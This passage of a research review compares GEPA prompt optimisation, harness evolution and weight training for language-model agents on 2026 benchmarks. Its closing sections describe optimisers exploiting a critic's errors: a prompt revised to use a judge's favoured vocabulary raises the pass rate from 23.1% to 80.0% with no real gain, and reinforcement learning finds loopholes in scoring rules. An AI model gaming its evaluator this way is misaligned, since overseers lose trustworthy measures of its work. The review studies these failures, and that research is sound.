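GEPA sometimes revises a prompt that doesn't have the best average score, so that it can build on what that prompt does well. Suppose prompt A scores highest on six of ten validation tasks and prompt B on the other four. GEPA picks A to revise 60% of the time and B 40%. It excludes any prompt that another prompt matches or beats on every task.

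One of the systems answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search was a single sentence, and GEPA replaced it with instructions for finding what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the system should search for the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. GEPA scored 6% higher on average and up to 20% higher, with up to 35 times fewer attempts than the 24,000 GRPO used. The tasks covered question answering, fact-checking, mathematics, instruction following and privacy, so the result may not hold for coding agents.

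The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of changing prompts instead of weights. GEPA could use written feedback, while GRPO received only a score, and this difference may explain much of GEPA's advantage. The number of attempts doesn't include calls to the model that revises the prompts, and a longer prompt requires more computation each time it is used.

### Where prompt revision helped and where it failed

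Later results with GEPA vary widely. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from instructions about answer format, which turned near misses into exact matches. The result also comes from only one optimization run.

Prompt revision can also improve a critic used at run time. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied GEPA to the prompt of a reviewer that checks an agent's tool calls. Scores on two parts of a tool-calling benchmark rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points, while the prompt became about 4.5 times longer.

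In other experiments, GEPA failed to improve the prompt or added lessons that were too specific. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to use GEPA to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA hadn't found a prompt better than the original. Its only feedback was whether each response matched a human one, which may have given it little information for improving the prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a Terminal-Bench prompt from 5 lines to 195. The additions were lessons named after individual tasks, and the new prompt made the agent worse on other tasks.

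*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites two studies in which reinforcement learning outperformed methods that don't update weights. Chang and Chen (2026) found that GRPO beat prompt search on some tasks. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes in scoring rules, which could make a system worse at its real task.

### Changing the harness, then the weights

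In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between lasting text and trained weights. They improved an agent's harness (the instructions, tools and checks around the model) and then trained the model. In the main benchmark, DeepPlanning, agents plan multi-day trips, and a program scores each plan from 0 to 1. The researchers used 48 tasks for development and kept 72 for the final evaluation.

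In each round, another model, Kimi K3, read a summary of the agent's recent runs and proposed two changes to the harness. The system tested both and kept the better one if it met the acceptance rules. All the accepted changes for Qwen3.5-9B were to a file of written lessons, while those for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B also included new tools, such as one that checks whether a plan is complete.

The researchers then collected successful trajectories with the improved harness and fine-tuned each model on them. The table gives scores on the 72 final tasks:

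| Setup | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness and weights | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Improved harness | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Trained weights | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Both | 0.379 | 0.449 |

Each change alone produced a similar gain. Using both helped the smaller model more than either change alone, but by less than the sum of the two gains. The larger model did no better with both than with one.

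The harness mostly fixed problems with how the agents worked, such as repeating the same tool call or running out of steps. On the development tasks, these failures fell from 64% to 37% of runs for the 4B model and from 39% to 17% for the 9B model. The share of runs that avoided these failures but still produced a poor plan rose from 10% to 28% for the 4B model and stayed near a quarter for the 9B model. Weight training reduced the 9B model's share of these poor-plan runs from 28% to 5% on the final tasks.

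Tian and colleagues attribute the harness's limit to the summary that Kimi K3 read, which emphasised how the agent worked and didn't add up the reasons plans lost points. This explanation is plausible, but when they gave the proposing model this information in an experiment with Gemma 4 12B, they found no measurable gain.

The models trained on trajectories selected by score, not on critiques, but written lessons had helped shape those trajectories, much as human critiques shaped the corrected programs in ILF. As a control, the researchers trained the 9B model on the same trajectories with the agent's outputs shuffled, and its score fell from 0.379 to 0.152. This shows that the content of the trajectories mattered, but not whether training on successful runs with the original harness would have helped the models just as much.

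The number of attempts each step needs is hard to separate for the same reason. Testing the 26 proposed changes for the 4B model took 4,992 attempts. Collecting its training trajectories took only 384, but those attempts used the harness that the testing had produced. The researchers also didn't test whether spending the same number of attempts on search at run time would have worked as well.

Some gains couldn't be trained into the weights. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks, an improved harness raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on 117 new tasks from 0.256 to 0.344, but weight training added nothing. Most of the harness's gain during development came from keeping the last two web pages in the model's context instead of one, and training can't supply a page that isn't in the context.

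### How lucky measurements overstate progress

Some of the changes that the harness loop kept had scored well partly by chance, as in Zeng and colleagues' experiments with agent skills. In three rounds with the 4B model, the chosen changes scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, but when Tian and colleagues measured the same harnesses again, they scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305. The original scores alone would have overstated progress by 0.02 to 0.04, a large error when the whole gain during development was 0.136.

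They also derive a limit on the average error from choosing the highest of K scores:

average overstatement ≤ s × √(2 ln K)

With one run per task, the random variation in one score, s, is about 0.023, so the overstatement could be as high as 0.05 to 0.06 with 10 to 30 candidates. The 9B model gained only 0.056 on the development tasks, so one run per task would not have been enough to distinguish that gain from luck. Averaging four runs halves the maximum overstatement.

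In an earlier experiment with the 9B model, the loop judged later changes against one lucky score and rejected eight candidates in a row. Tian and colleagues therefore remeasured every accepted harness before judging the next change. The 72 final tasks guard against a different problem, changes that improve results on the development tasks but not on others.

### What the comparisons held equal

An ideal experiment would take one policy and one set of critiques, and compare using the critiques once with using them to change a prompt or train the weights, at the same total cost. None of the main comparisons does this:

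| Comparison | Same policy | Same feedback | Same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF and training on human repairs | Yes | No, critiques or finished repairs | No, ILF also trains a refiner |
| CTRL and other critics | Yes | No, the critic is what changes | Same number of rounds, but CTRL adds training |
| GEPA and GRPO | Yes | No, text or scores | No, GEPA uses fewer attempts |
| Improved harness and trained weights | Yes | No, run summaries or successful trajectories | No |

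Two other studies from 2026 compare GEPA with weight training and control for some of the differences. *Explore More, Validate Less* starts GEPA and DPO, a weight-training method, from the same model and tests them on the same examples, but DPO learns from preferences between answers while GEPA uses written feedback. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* gives GEPA and its own weight-training method the same 1,000 training prompts, but GEPA's feedback there is only a match or a mismatch.

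Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an updated agent with an unchanged one on new tasks under matched conditions, and reporting costs and any tasks on which the updated agent did worse. This would show whether the update helped, but showing that critiques are better used for training than in a revision loop would also require giving the unchanged agent the same critiques.

### A critic's errors in weights, selection and prompts

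All of these methods can also exploit the critic's mistakes. Wahi's single-author paper compares how this happens when methods update weights, select outputs or change prompts. The paper presents a theoretical framework and contains no new experiments with language models.

Its main example is a calculation with five possible outputs, whose true quality ranges from 0 to 0.9. Before optimization, the average quality is 0.31. Critic A overrates two rare, poor outputs, while critic B overrates the most common output, which has a quality of 0. The table shows the true quality after strong optimization:

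| Method | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible change, standing in for weight training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n with up to 4,096 samples | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Restricted change, standing in for a prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With critic A, quality rises to about 0.67 under weight training and about 0.68 under best-of-n, then falls. The restricted change does best because it can't concentrate entirely on the rare outputs. With critic B, this restriction offers little protection because the overrated output is already common. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on where the critic's errors are. It also depends on how far Wahi lets each method go, so the numbers don't show which method is safest in practice.

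A prompt can exploit a judge, as in a case from a working system that Wahi first reported in another paper. After an automated change to the prompt, the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision, the share of reported defects that were real, didn't change.

Unlike a bad choice in best-of-n, a mistake in a prompt affects every later task that uses the prompt. But a developer can read the prompt and restore an earlier version, which is much easier than finding the same mistake in a model's weights. Limiting the length of edits is only a partial safeguard, because a single sentence can change an agent's behaviour considerably.

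Combining the methods can also compound their errors. If a prompt change increases the share of overrated attempts from 0.1% to 2%, the chance that a pool of 16 contains at least one rises from about 1.6% to 28%. Best-of-n will probably choose an overrated attempt if the pool contains one. If developers later train the policy on the selected attempts, the mistake can persist even after they undo the prompt change.
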